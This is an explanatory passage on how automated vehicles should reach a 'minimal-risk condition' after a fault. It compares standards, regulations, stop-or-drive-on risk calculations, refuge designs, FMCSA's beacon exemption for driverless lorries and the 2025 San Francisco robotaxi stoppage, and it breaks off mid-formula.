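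J3016 also has a term that might resolve the problem with Level 3, "failure mitigation strategy". This is a function of the vehicle, not of the ADS, that brings the car to a controlled stop if the ADS is incapacitated or if a Level 3 user fails to respond for a prolonged time. If the Level 3 stop belongs under this term, it isn't an MRC, and step 4 no longer applies to it. But two cars could then make the same in-lane stop and have different levels, because one manufacturer attributes the stop to the ADS and the other to the vehicle. The ISO standard adopts this definition, yet its introduction also lists a Level 3 user's failure to take over among the events that make the ADS perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM). "Prolonged" may be meant to separate the two cases, but the definition doesn't specify a duration.

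### Attainable and expected conditions

Walker Smith proposes to split the term. The attainable MRC is the state that the car can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state that it should reach given the limits of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not those of the ADS. He illustrates the difference with three emergencies for a Level 4 car:

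| Event | Attainable | Expected | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A deer strike destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

The car does the same thing each time, and it also turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. With a broken driveshaft, even a perfect ADS might be unable to get the car to the shoulder, and in the blizzard no vehicle could get through. After the deer strike, the shoulder may be free and the car can still drive there, but the ADS can no longer tell whether the way is clear.

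At minimum, the expected MRC requires the car to stop outside any active travel lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A manufacturer cannot lower this minimum by building a worse system. If an ADS loses its main power supply and has no adequate backup, the expected place to stop is still the shoulder, and the car has failed to reach it. The minimum is the same at Level 3 and Level 4, but the human driver has to meet it at Level 3 and the ADS at Level 4.

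In Walker Smith's view, not every failure deserves blame, but a failed ADS should still reduce the risk as far as it can. A human driver blinded in a deer strike might also stop in the lane, but engineers can't redesign humans the way they can redesign an ADS, for example by adding spare sensors.

The split would change how BSI's shuttle is classified. The shuttle halts at once because its lidar is damaged, and BSI calls the result an MRC. Under Walker Smith's test, the same halt would be a failure of the ADS if there was a free space at the kerb, because the lidar is part of the ADS. Both descriptions can be useful, because the shuttle was right to halt, but its operator should still want to know how often damaged sensors leave shuttles standing in the road.

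The floor is less clear when the car can reach the shoulder but getting there is dangerous. A car in the left lane of a busy four-lane motorway may have to cross three lanes of fast traffic. The surroundings do not strictly prevent this, but crossing might be riskier than stopping in the lane. In principle, one could decide by comparing $r_{\text{sound}}$ for the two places, but that requires estimating the danger of being stopped in fast traffic, which varies greatly with the road.

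### Where the driving system ends

Walker Smith admits that his proposal requires a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to draw. He asks whether a brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes on command, belongs to the ADS. The answer might depend on whether a conventional car would have the same part. In a vehicle designed from the start for automated driving, all the systems may be closely integrated.

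Suppose the steering motor fails in two robotaxis, and both stop in their lane. One is a converted production car, whose human drivers also relied on that motor for power steering. The other has no steering wheel, so only the ADS used its motor. If the motor counts as part of the vehicle in the converted car but as part of the ADS in the other, the same fault and stop are a success for one company and a failure for the other. A company could also improve its record by classifying more components as part of the vehicle.

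A case from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, is harder still. A car loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic, and its reserve battery would run out before it could reach the side of the road. The consortium accepts a stop in the lane. Under Walker Smith's test, the traffic excuses the stop because it is part of the surroundings, but a small reserve battery does not if it belongs to the ADS. Either lighter traffic or a larger battery would have let the car reach the shoulder, so the test gives no clear result until someone decides how long the reserve should last.

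One way to make this distinction is to ask whether a competent human driver in the same car could have reached the shoulder. This test fits Walker Smith's comparison of the ADS to a driver and works well for the deer strike and the driveshaft. It works less well for cars without human controls, where both the driver and the controls have to be imagined. Regulators could avoid some disputes by requiring each manufacturer to list the components of its ADS before approval. The proposal is therefore most useful for failures of sensors and driving software, and least useful for shared parts such as brakes, steering and batteries.

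### From a straight stop to the road shoulder

The consortium sorts MRCs into two groups. In a "park vehicle" stop, the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it well enough to leave the driving lane. In a "stop-in-path", it can only make a controlled stop in its present lane or path. The consortium prefers parking but accepts a stop in path when traffic blocks the way to the roadside, when an axle breaks, when several redundant sensors contradict each other, or when a flood or fallen tree closes the road. It asks standards bodies to settle when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is.

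Walker Smith would disagree about some of these cases. Sensors that contradict each other are a problem within the ADS, so he would expect the car to reach the shoulder if it was free.

ISO divides the manoeuvres into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. Its 2024 standard covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest types: Type 1, a straight stop, and Type 2, an in-lane stop in which the car also has to steer to stay in its lane. More capable types add more sideways movement, up to leaving the lane for the shoulder.

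How much the two simplest types differ depends on speed and the shape of the road. Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² on a bend with a radius of 500 m. From 10 m/s it stops within 12.5 m, and a straight path takes it only about 16 cm off the curve of the lane. From 25 m/s it needs 78 m, and a straight path takes it about 6 m off the curve, more than the width of a lane. A straight stop that is acceptable on a town street could therefore put the car into oncoming traffic or off the road on a fast bend.

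The ADS selects the type of MRM that best reduces the risk, given the state of the vehicle and traffic, and may change type during the manoeuvre. If the way to the shoulder closes, a car could switch to an in-lane stop. The standard gives principles for this choice but no algorithm. It calls for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, so an MRM is not an emergency stop. Collision avoidance keeps running separately during the manoeuvre. "Achievable" is close to Walker Smith's attainable MRC, because a car whose ADS can only stop in a straight line has no better option.

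The standard doesn't cover how an ADS detects a failure or decides to start an MRM. ISO says this is because many different cases can start one and the industry hasn't agreed how to classify them. The industry also hasn't fully agreed on the stops themselves. AVSC (2025) published a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles to try to give the industry common terms.

### Hierarchies of conditions

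A single minimal-risk condition (MRC) cannot suit every fault. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for hierarchies of MRCs because a system can degrade in many ways during a trip. They start from the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to operate. A manufacturer can limit that argument to the operational design domain (ODD), but must then show that the car will stay inside the ODD throughout operation. An MRC gives the car a state to move to when it would otherwise leave the ODD.

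A simple hierarchy, invented here to show the idea, might look like this:

| Stopping place, best first | What the car must still be able to do |
|---|---|
| Parking area off the road | Drive normally for several minutes |
| Road shoulder | See to the side, change lanes and steer |
| Current lane | Follow the lane and brake |
| Straight ahead | Brake |

The car goes to the highest place in the table it can still reach safely. If it loses its side sensors, it drops to the third row. If it then loses track of the lane markings, it drops to the fourth. Each fault removes only some of the options, so engineers can make a separate safety argument for each row. They also have to show that the car detects the fault in time, because a car that has not detected the loss of its side sensors will still try to reach the shoulder.

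Walker Smith made a similar proposal some years before his essay. His list of options ranged from stopping on the spot, through stopping in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder or on a wide shoulder, to stopping in a parking lot or in front of a hospital emergency department. As the hospital example suggests, the best place may depend on the passenger. For a passenger having a heart attack, a quiet parking area may be worse than a busy street with an ambulance nearby.

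A fixed order of stopping places can also fail in the same way as ranked rules. A narrow shoulder just beyond a blind bend may be a worse place to stop than a straight lane in slow traffic, even though shoulders rank above lanes. So the order must change with the road and the traffic, or the controller must compare the risks of particular places.

### What the binding rules require

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them. UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system has to start a minimum risk manoeuvre, switch on the hazard lights and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The original regulation required the car to stay in its lane during the manoeuvre, but an amendment adopted in 2022 allowed systems to change lanes.

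The newer UN rules cover automated driving more generally and exist in two forms, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The June 2026 vote did not make either one binding everywhere. The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries that they had six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027, except in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it.

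The UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) replace "minimal" with "mitigated" and keep the abbreviation MRC. The new word is weaker, since a mitigated risk only has to be lower than it was. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not. A feature that needs one must bring the vehicle to a mitigated-risk condition if the user is missing or does not respond.

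The rules specify when the car needs an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the car should normally be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Possible outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot, and the choice may depend on the situation and the system's capabilities. This is close to Walker Smith's attainable MRC, but without the minimum he sets.

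This flexibility is deliberate. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case can cover each fault and road in detail, unlike a short list of permitted stopping places. However, approval authorities in different countries may accept different stops for the same car.

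Monitoring might catch a poor choice afterwards, but one reporting category has a gap. Manufacturers have to report when an ADS fails to achieve an MRC that it needs. SAE's April 2026 proposal, *ADS*, points out that the regulation does not require such a report when the car achieves an MRC in an unsafe place, a term it does not define. Nor does it require one when conflicts with other traffic occur while the car is stopped there. A car that loses its sensors and stops in a motorway lane therefore counts as having achieved an MRC under this category. Regulators would need to count such stops separately to find out how often cars fall short of the expected MRC.

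The difference between the two kinds of feature is also unsettled. In another April proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE objected to a draft passage that suggested a lower standard for features without a fallback user. SAE wanted the guidance to say that both kinds, after leaving the ODD, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. A further proposal a few days later, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under 30 April, recommended not explaining how the two kinds handle fallbacks, because the expert group had not fully explored the matter. The guidance may not be final until March 2027, when the UN's vehicle-regulation forum could adopt it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

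### Is a rule conflict a reason to start a fallback?

None of these documents, including the ISO and SAE taxonomy and BSI's glossary, lists rule conflict as a reason for a fallback. ISO's 2024 standard adds only one trigger to the taxonomy's two, a Level 3 user who does not take over. The consortium's list includes conflicting sensor data, but sensors that disagree about a lorry's position create uncertainty, not a conflict between rules. AUTOCRYPT and SAE describe the UN rules' triggers as an absent or unresponsive user and an exit from the ODD.

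Some definitions of a minimal-risk condition (MRC) are broad enough to include a stop caused by a rule conflict. The ISO and SAE definition applies when a trip "cannot or should not be continued", and a trip that can continue only by breaking a rule arguably should not. BSI's current definition says only "cannot". The road in the lorry driver example is not physically closed, so it is harder to argue under BSI's wording that a car waiting behind him is in an MRC.

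ISO's description of the manoeuvre suggests the opposite. A car performs an MRM only when its ADS cannot continue the driving task, and continuing that task includes temporary stops within the ODD. Under the ISO standard, the car behind the broken-down lorry could therefore wait there for an hour without having to look for a safer place.

A manufacturer could close this gap by excluding from the ODD any road where the only way past an obstacle crosses a solid line. The consortium already treats a blocked road with no usable shoulder as outside the ODD, and the car should stop there and wait for someone to clear the obstruction or for the fleet operator to deal with it. With the solid-line exclusion, meeting the lorry would also count as leaving the ODD and start a fallback. But the car would detect that it had left the ODD only when it reached the lorry, and another manufacturer with a wider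 ODD could treat the same scene as ordinary driving.

A drawback of starting a minimal-risk maneuver is that, under the ISO standard, the car cannot then return to normal driving automatically. If the recovery truck clears the lane after ten minutes, a car that was waiting normally drives off, while a car in a minimal-risk condition may stay there until someone releases it. A sensible compromise would be to wait normally at first, and start the maneuver only if the wait passes a limit or the place becomes dangerous.

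The fallback can itself run into a rule conflict. On a long bridge with no shoulder and a ban on stopping, a car with failing sensors breaks one rule if it stops and another if it drives on when it can't see properly. ISO allows a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) to break traffic regulations to minimise risk, and gives an in-lane stop as its example. SAE's wording for the UN guidance requires the car to aim for a place that is both safe and lawful, but the bridge has no such place within reach.

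## How dangerous is it to stop in fast traffic?

A car that stops in a motorway lane relies on every driver behind it to notice in time. The danger lasts as long as the car stays there, and it grows with the speed of the traffic, because faster drivers need more distance to stop and hit harder if they fail. Stopping can still be the best choice for a car that can barely detect the road. The decision requires comparing the risk of staying in the lane with the risk of driving on to a safer place to stop.

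### What a following driver needs

A driver who sees a stationary car ahead takes time to react and then distance to brake. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $b$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², the distances are these:

| Speed | Travelled while reacting | Travelled while braking | Total | Energy of an unbraked impact (50 km/h = 1) |
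|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 16 m | 37 m | 1 |
| 110 km/h | 46 m | 78 m | 124 m | 4.8 |
| 130 km/h | 54 m | 109 m | 163 m | 6.8 |

Even a small shortfall in stopping distance can cause a hard crash, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. Suppose a car has stopped just beyond a bend, where approaching drivers first see it from 100 m away. Drivers travelling at 50 km/h can stop with 63 m to spare, but those travelling at 110 km/h need another 24 m and hit the car at about 61 km/h.

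Other vehicles can also hide a stationary car. If two drivers are travelling 2 seconds apart and the first swerves round the stationary car 1 second before reaching it, the second driver sees it only when it is 3 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h this is 42 m, just enough to stop. At 110 km/h it is 92 m, and a driver who cannot change lane hits the car at about 70 km/h.

In *Automated vehicles*, a paper about what happens after an automated car has stopped, Kröger and Brettin (2026) likewise attribute the greater danger on motorways to the difference in speed. They add that drivers in towns are more used to stopped vehicles and may pay them more attention. If surprise lengthens a motorway driver's reaction time to 2.5 seconds, the stopping distance at 110 km/h rises from 124 m to 154 m.

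Planners such as Geisslinger's estimate injuries from how much each vehicle's speed changes in a crash. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, presents two formulas for this change. When a car at 110 km/h hits a stationary car of the same mass, the formula from Geisslinger's planner gives a change of 55 km/h for each car. The formula by Glaser and colleagues gives 110 km/h, which would be right only if the cars bounced apart without losing energy. Real cars crumple, so 55 km/h is more realistic, but planners using different formulas could still produce very different injury estimates for the same stop. If a 40-tonne lorry at 90 km/h hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car, even the first formula gives a change of 87 km/h for the car.

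### From crash counts to a risk per second

These calculations show what happens when a driver reacts too late, but not how often that happens. Crash records can help estimate this only if they also show how long vehicles were stopped on the road. Suppose police record 100 collisions with broken-down vehicles in a year. If there were 10,000 breakdowns of ten minutes each, the risk per second stopped would be 600 times as high as if there were a million of an hour each.

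Crash figures also depend on what the records count as a collision with a disabled vehicle. One count might combine cars stopped on the shoulder with cars stopped in a lane, and include cars that had already crashed or people struck while standing outside. Comparing whole roads can also mislead. Some English motorways open the hard shoulder to traffic at busy times and provide separate emergency areas, and a car that cannot reach one is more likely to stop in a running lane. Such a road could have fewer crashes overall than a conventional motorway and still be more dangerous for a car that has to stop.

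Data on breakdowns of human-driven cars only partly apply to automated stops. An approaching driver faces much the same obstacle whether a person or a computer stopped the car, so the risk per second in a given lane should be similar if the lights and warnings are similar. But the length of the stop may be quite different. A person with a failing engine can often see well enough to coast to the shoulder, whereas a car with failed sensors may have to stop where it is, and a car with nobody at the wheel may stay there until staff arrive. An empty car puts no occupants at risk, but a robotaxi's passengers might get out into traffic. Companies therefore need to combine the risk per second from human-driven breakdowns with their own records of where their vehicles stop and for how long.

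Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, reported that 34 lorries covered more than 500,000 miles from October 2025 to January 2026. They stood with their warning beacons flashing for nearly 10 hours in total, and nobody hit them. The figures appear in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US regulator of commercial lorries.

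Ten hours without a crash is too little to show that such stops are safe. For those 36,000 seconds, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence, of 3 in 36,000 per second. At that limit, a 20-minute stop would lead to a crash about one time in ten. The true risk is probably far lower, but showing that it is below one in a million per second would take about 830 hours without a crash. The figures also do not separate stops on the shoulder from stops in a lane, which may differ greatly in risk.

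### Stop here or drive on?

Let $q_s$ be the risk of a crash per second of standing and $T$ the number of seconds until someone moves the car. Let $q_d$ be the risk per kilometre of driving in the degraded state and $D$ the distance to a refuge in kilometres. Stopping at once is better when

$$q_s\,T < q_d\,D$$

In a hypothetical case, a car has lost some of its sensors on a motorway. The nearest refuge is 3 km ahead, and a recovery crew would take 20 minutes to reach the car. The assumed risk is 1 in a million per second for standing in the lane and 2 in 10,000 per kilometre for driving on.

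- **Stopping in the lane** carries a risk of 1,200 in a million, or 12 in 10,000.
- **Driving to the refuge** carries a risk of 6 in 10,000.

The car should therefore drive on. Stopping would be better if the crew could clear the lane in less than 10 minutes, or if the fault raised the risk of driving above 4 in 10,000 per kilometre. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. Kröger and Brettin compare similar options but don't give values for the risks either.

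The inequality treats all crashes as equally bad. If the car drives on at 60 km/h and a car at 110 km/h hits it from behind, the closing speed is 50 km/h, and the impact has about a fifth of the energy it would have if the car were standing still. Suppose a crash into the standing car does five times as much harm on average. Stopping is then better only if the crew arrives within 2 minutes. Driving on could also injure someone who was in no danger before, such as a worker beside the road, so $q_d$ has to include more than collisions from behind.

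Driving very slowly in the lane gives up much of this advantage. At 20 km/h, the car would take 9 minutes to cover the 3 km, with traffic approaching it at a relative speed of 90 km/h, which is not much better than standing in the lane for the same time.

Changing lanes adds a risk that does not depend on distance. If the car must cross three lanes to reach the refuge, at a risk of 2 in 10,000 per lane, the lane changes add 6 in 10,000. This brings the total risk of driving on to 12 in 10,000, the same as stopping.

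The controller may not know either side of the inequality well. The car's recovery time depends on other people, and the faults that make driving dangerous can also keep the controller from judging how dangerous it is. Engineers could estimate $q_d$ in advance for each kind of fault, so that the car only has to identify the fault while driving.

### Shoulders, refuge lanes and safe harbours

Road builders can shorten the distance to a refuge. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026), a study from Valencia, compared the hard shoulder with two kinds of refuge designed for automated vehicles. An emergency refuge lane is a row of parking slots just outside the shoulder, which leaves the shoulder free. A safe harbour is a small car park, typically on the unused land between the ramps of a motorway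 interchange, and a barrier separates it from the main road.

The hard shoulder is the easiest to reach and the most exposed to traffic. Safe harbours are the best protected but the rarest, so a damaged car may have to drive a long way to one. Refuge lanes are a compromise. García and colleagues recommend that road authorities combine them, because a car that stops further from traffic may have to drive longer with a fault.

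The best choice changes with the length of the stop, as the motorway example shows when we add an invented risk for each place. The risk of driving is still 2 in 10,000 per kilometre. The risk of standing, per second, is 1 in a million in the lane, 0.3 in a million on the shoulder, 0.05 in a million in the refuge lane and practically zero in the safe harbour.

| Stopping place | Distance to it | Total risk, 20-minute stop | Total risk, 2-hour stop |
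|---|---|---|---|
| Current lane | 0 km | 12 in 10,000 | 72 in 10,000 |
| Hard shoulder | 0.5 km | 4.6 in 10,000 | 22.6 in 10,000 |
| Refuge lane | 3 km | 6.6 in 10,000 | 9.6 in 10,000 |
| Safe harbour | 8 km | 16 in 10,000 | 16 in 10,000 |

The shoulder is best for the short stop and the refuge lane for the long one. The safe harbour becomes the best choice only if the stop lasts more than about five and a half hours, though it would be worth using for much shorter stops if the car had a milder fault or were closer to an interchange.

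To find out how long the slots in a refuge lane should be, García and colleagues had three people drive their own cars past a parked car and pull in ahead of it. Each driver did this ten times at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. On average, the cars needed slots of about 10 to 11 m at the lowest speed and 12.4 to 12.9 m at the highest, so the researchers recommend at least 13 m.

That figure leaves little margin. It is close to the average at 30 km/h, and the attempts varied so much that perhaps a third or more would have needed a longer slot. The drivers could also see normally, and García and colleagues acknowledge that a car with serious sensor faults may need more room and that a tow truck has to fit in front of it. They did not test lorries, but suggest that one could use two or three slots in a row.

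Stopping places can also run out, because bad weather can take many cars out of their operational design domain (ODD) at once. Suppose a motorway carries 1,500 vehicles an hour in one direction, a tenth of them automated, and a storm exceeds the limits of all the automated ones. In ten minutes, 25 cars would need somewhere to stop. A refuge lane with ten slots would be about 150 m long and would fill in four minutes.

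Safe harbours can hold more, but their size depends on the interchange. With tight ramps, García and colleagues calculate space for 12 cars in each direction if the exit and entrance ramps are 125 m apart, and for 100 if they are 250 m apart. With wide, gentle ramps, the shorter distance leaves no room. Many design standards forbid extra access points along a ramp, so authorities would have to change those standards before building safe harbours there. The designs are still concepts that nobody has tested at scale with automated traffic.

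### Drivers who take back control

A person in the driver's seat may interrupt the stop. Karakaya studied this in a driving simulator with 56 people. Each rode in a self-driving car in the right lane of a motorway. The car twice performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) because of an obstacle ahead, stopping once in its own lane and once on the shoulder.

The simulated automation made no mistakes, so drivers who did nothing stopped safely. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers intervened in at least one of the two stops, on average about 6 seconds after the transition began. Most of these drivers steered left to overtake the obstacle. They did not always notice traffic coming up from behind, and four of them crashed.

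For one group of drivers, Karakaya disconnected the brake and accelerator pedals and made the steering wheel hard to turn. This did not significantly reduce the number of interventions, and the group had more dangerous events in total than the drivers who kept full control. Drivers could still force the wheel to turn, but they could no longer brake or accelerate properly. Karakaya concludes that blocking interventions would also require blocking the steering, which is possible only in cars without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

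A survey in the same dissertation helps explain why drivers intervened. Karakaya showed 49 people videos of different manoeuvres, and they preferred a lane change, ideally to the left, over a standstill. When asked to choose where the car should finally stop, they preferred the shoulder. Many drivers apparently wanted to get past the obstacle and thought stopping was the wrong response. If the car stopped because of a hidden fault, drivers would have no obstacle to overtake, so they might intervene less often, or differently.

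The result does not apply to a robotaxi whose passengers have no controls. Even in a private car, the occupants may have been reading or resting when the stop began. *What Just Happened?* (Cortez, Large and Burnett, 2021) points out that the manoeuvre may then surprise them completely, making their reactions hard to predict. A warning that explains both the stop and the traffic alongside could help. In later work, Karakaya tested a display that supported the decision in this way, projected onto the driver's view of the road, and concluded that such support can reduce the risk under some conditions.

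Drivers who let the car stop were also in danger, because most of them then pulled out from a standstill to pass the obstacle on the left, into traffic moving at full speed.

### Leaving the stopping place

A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 15 seconds and 233 m to reach 110 km/h from a standstill. If it pulls straight into the lane, a vehicle already travelling at 110 km/h gains 233 m on it in that time. The car needs a gap of more than 233 m behind it, or 7.6 seconds of empty road, unless the following driver brakes. A long, clear shoulder lets the car build up speed before it joins the traffic, which is why García and colleagues want space to accelerate beyond each refuge lane.

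Kröger and Brettin argue that regulations pay too little attention to this stage. Under the EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal-risk condition (MRC) only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. They found no guidance on what to do if the cause remains, or if the car can still drive despite a partial fault, such as the loss of a backup power supply. National rules also differ. In Germany, a remote operator may propose another manoeuvre, whereas in Switzerland, only a driver who is present may move the car if the automated driving system (ADS) cannot leave the stopping place itself.

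They say the operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place with reduced capabilities. If the car is in a motorway lane, they want operators to check immediately whether it can continue or reach the shoulder. But moving it can increase the danger, because the connection might fail halfway, a fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement might surprise drivers who expected the car to stay where it was.

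The stop-or-continue comparison still works at this point, but it should include only the time left until the crew arrives. If a car has stood in the lane for 15 minutes and a crew will arrive in 5, the first 15 minutes should not count in favour of moving it. If the operator then learns that the crew is still half an hour away, $T$ rises from 300 seconds to 1,800, and limping to the shoulder may become the safer choice.

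Waiting is often the better choice for a car stopped on the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin write that an operator may reasonably leave a working car there because merging into fast traffic is too dangerous, even if the rain that stopped it has passed. Some cars will have no acceptable option because staying and leaving are both too risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that an automated car should perhaps not use roads where its fallback would leave it in that position.

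To explore these decisions, they held two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and drew up trees of possible events for five of the nearly 30 causes of a stop they had listed. In most of the cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design limits. The trees show which decisions manufacturers and regulators have to prepare for, but not how often each one will arise.

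### A lorry with nobody to set out triangles

When a lorry stops on an American highway for anything other than ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the driver places one triangle about 3 m from the lorry and another about 30 m from it, both towards approaching traffic, and the third 30 m beyond the lorry. Near a bend or the top of a hill, a triangle can be placed up to 150 m away in the direction of the obstructed view.

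A triangle warns drivers before they can see the lorry. In the earlier example, drivers came round a bend at 110 km/h, saw the vehicle from 100 m away and hit it at 61 km/h. A triangle 30 m behind it would give them 130 m. They need 124 m to stop, so they would stop in time if they braked as soon as they saw the triangle. One commenter in Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026) argued that the main purpose of triangles is to provide "advance warning distance" and not simply to be visible.

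A driverless lorry has nobody to put out warning triangles. In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked FMCSA to let all operators of driverless lorries use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024, saying in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) that the companies had not specified the beacons precisely enough or shown that the beacons would be as safe as triangles nationwide.

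The companies had submitted two studies. In the one Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove past a stopped lorry on a test track. In daylight, just after a curve, all 12 drivers in the triangle test detected and recognised the lorry, but only 9 of 12 did so in the beacon test. FMCSA gave this result considerable weight because a fixed beacon should be least effective on a curve. But with so few drivers, all three misses would fall on the same device by chance about one time in five, even if the two devices worked equally well.

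Aurora's study recorded more than 7,000 vehicles passing a lorry on the shoulder of a Texas motorway. Overall, slightly more drivers slowed down, moved over or otherwise responded to beacons than to triangles. But the beacons did worse in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting, and the study tested each device for only 8 minutes in each combination. Neither study included a lorry with no warning device, so FMCSA could not tell whether drivers were reacting to the beacons or to the lorry.

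Aurora sued, dropped the case after receiving a temporary waiver in 2025, and applied again in April 2026. FMCSA granted a five-year exemption on 7 October 2026. As Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, the exemption covers any qualifying operator of Level 4 lorries that notifies the agency. The beacons must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, while the ordinary hazard lights keep flashing. If a crash happens when the beacons should be on, the operator must report it within five days. Operators must also report on their operations every year.

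The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, opposed the exemption. *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), an article in the association's magazine, Land Line, reports that the association argued the studies did not cover enough curves, hills, weather, trailer types or failures. A triangle on the road needs no power, but the association objected that beacons depend on the lorry's electrical systems, which may be what has failed, and might be hard to see if the lorry is on its side.

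FMCSA replied that triangles can also fall over, and that people may place them wrongly or be too badly hurt in a crash to place them at all. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. This is a reasonable answer about reliability, but it leaves out distance. A beacon on the cab is at the front of the lorry, further from approaching drivers than even the nearest triangle, so they have to see it from further away to get the same warning. However, it can start flashing at once, while a driver has up to ten minutes to put out triangles. Beacons also spare human drivers a dangerous walk along the road, although the exemption does not cover conventional lorries.

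Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van on some of the same roads as Aurora, challenged the earlier waivers in court, arguing that he might crash into a stopped lorry that had no warning triangles out. FMCSA called that risk speculative, and on 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. That same day, he asked the court to reconsider.

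Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Aurora planned to have 30,000 driverless lorries on American highways by 2030. The exemption's reports could then provide much better evidence on stopping. If lorries stop as often and for as long as they did under the waiver, a fleet of 200 would take about three and a half years to accumulate 830 hours of standing with beacons on, while a fleet of 30,000 would take about nine days.

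## What has happened when driverless cars stopped and stayed put?

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in the road in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Neither stoppage seems to have begun with a rule conflict. In San Francisco, the cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Police in Wuhan blamed a system malfunction, but nobody has published the details. The danger was different in a 2023 accident, when a robotaxi run by the company Cruise stopped and then did further harm by moving to the side of the road.

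### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that this worked without notable problems from noon, when the first signals failed, until about 5 pm. Requests then rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back. It had been returning some to the depot since about 3 pm, because its own facilities had lost power too.

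Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published in the following days. According to the later filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

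Robotaxis made over 1,500 stops, an average of nearly two per car, though the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops in ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, cars would have made more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without waiting two minutes or more. But a few stopped cars can block a junction. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

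This was a case of uncertainty. The four-way-stop rule allowed the cars to proceed, but they sometimes needed confirmation that doing so was safe and appropriate. That caution makes sense, because a signal that looks dark might be a working red light that the cameras can't read. But once a car had requested confirmation, it was deadlocked until an answer came from outside.

Philip Koopman, the safety specialist, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Keeping the service running explains why the stoppage grew, but the software also contributed by generating the requests. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

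### When requests outrun the staff

A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. In an invented example, 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. A blackout then raises the number of requests to 60 a minute. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and staff answer $\mu$, the queue $Q$ after $t$ minutes, and the wait $W$ for the newest request, are

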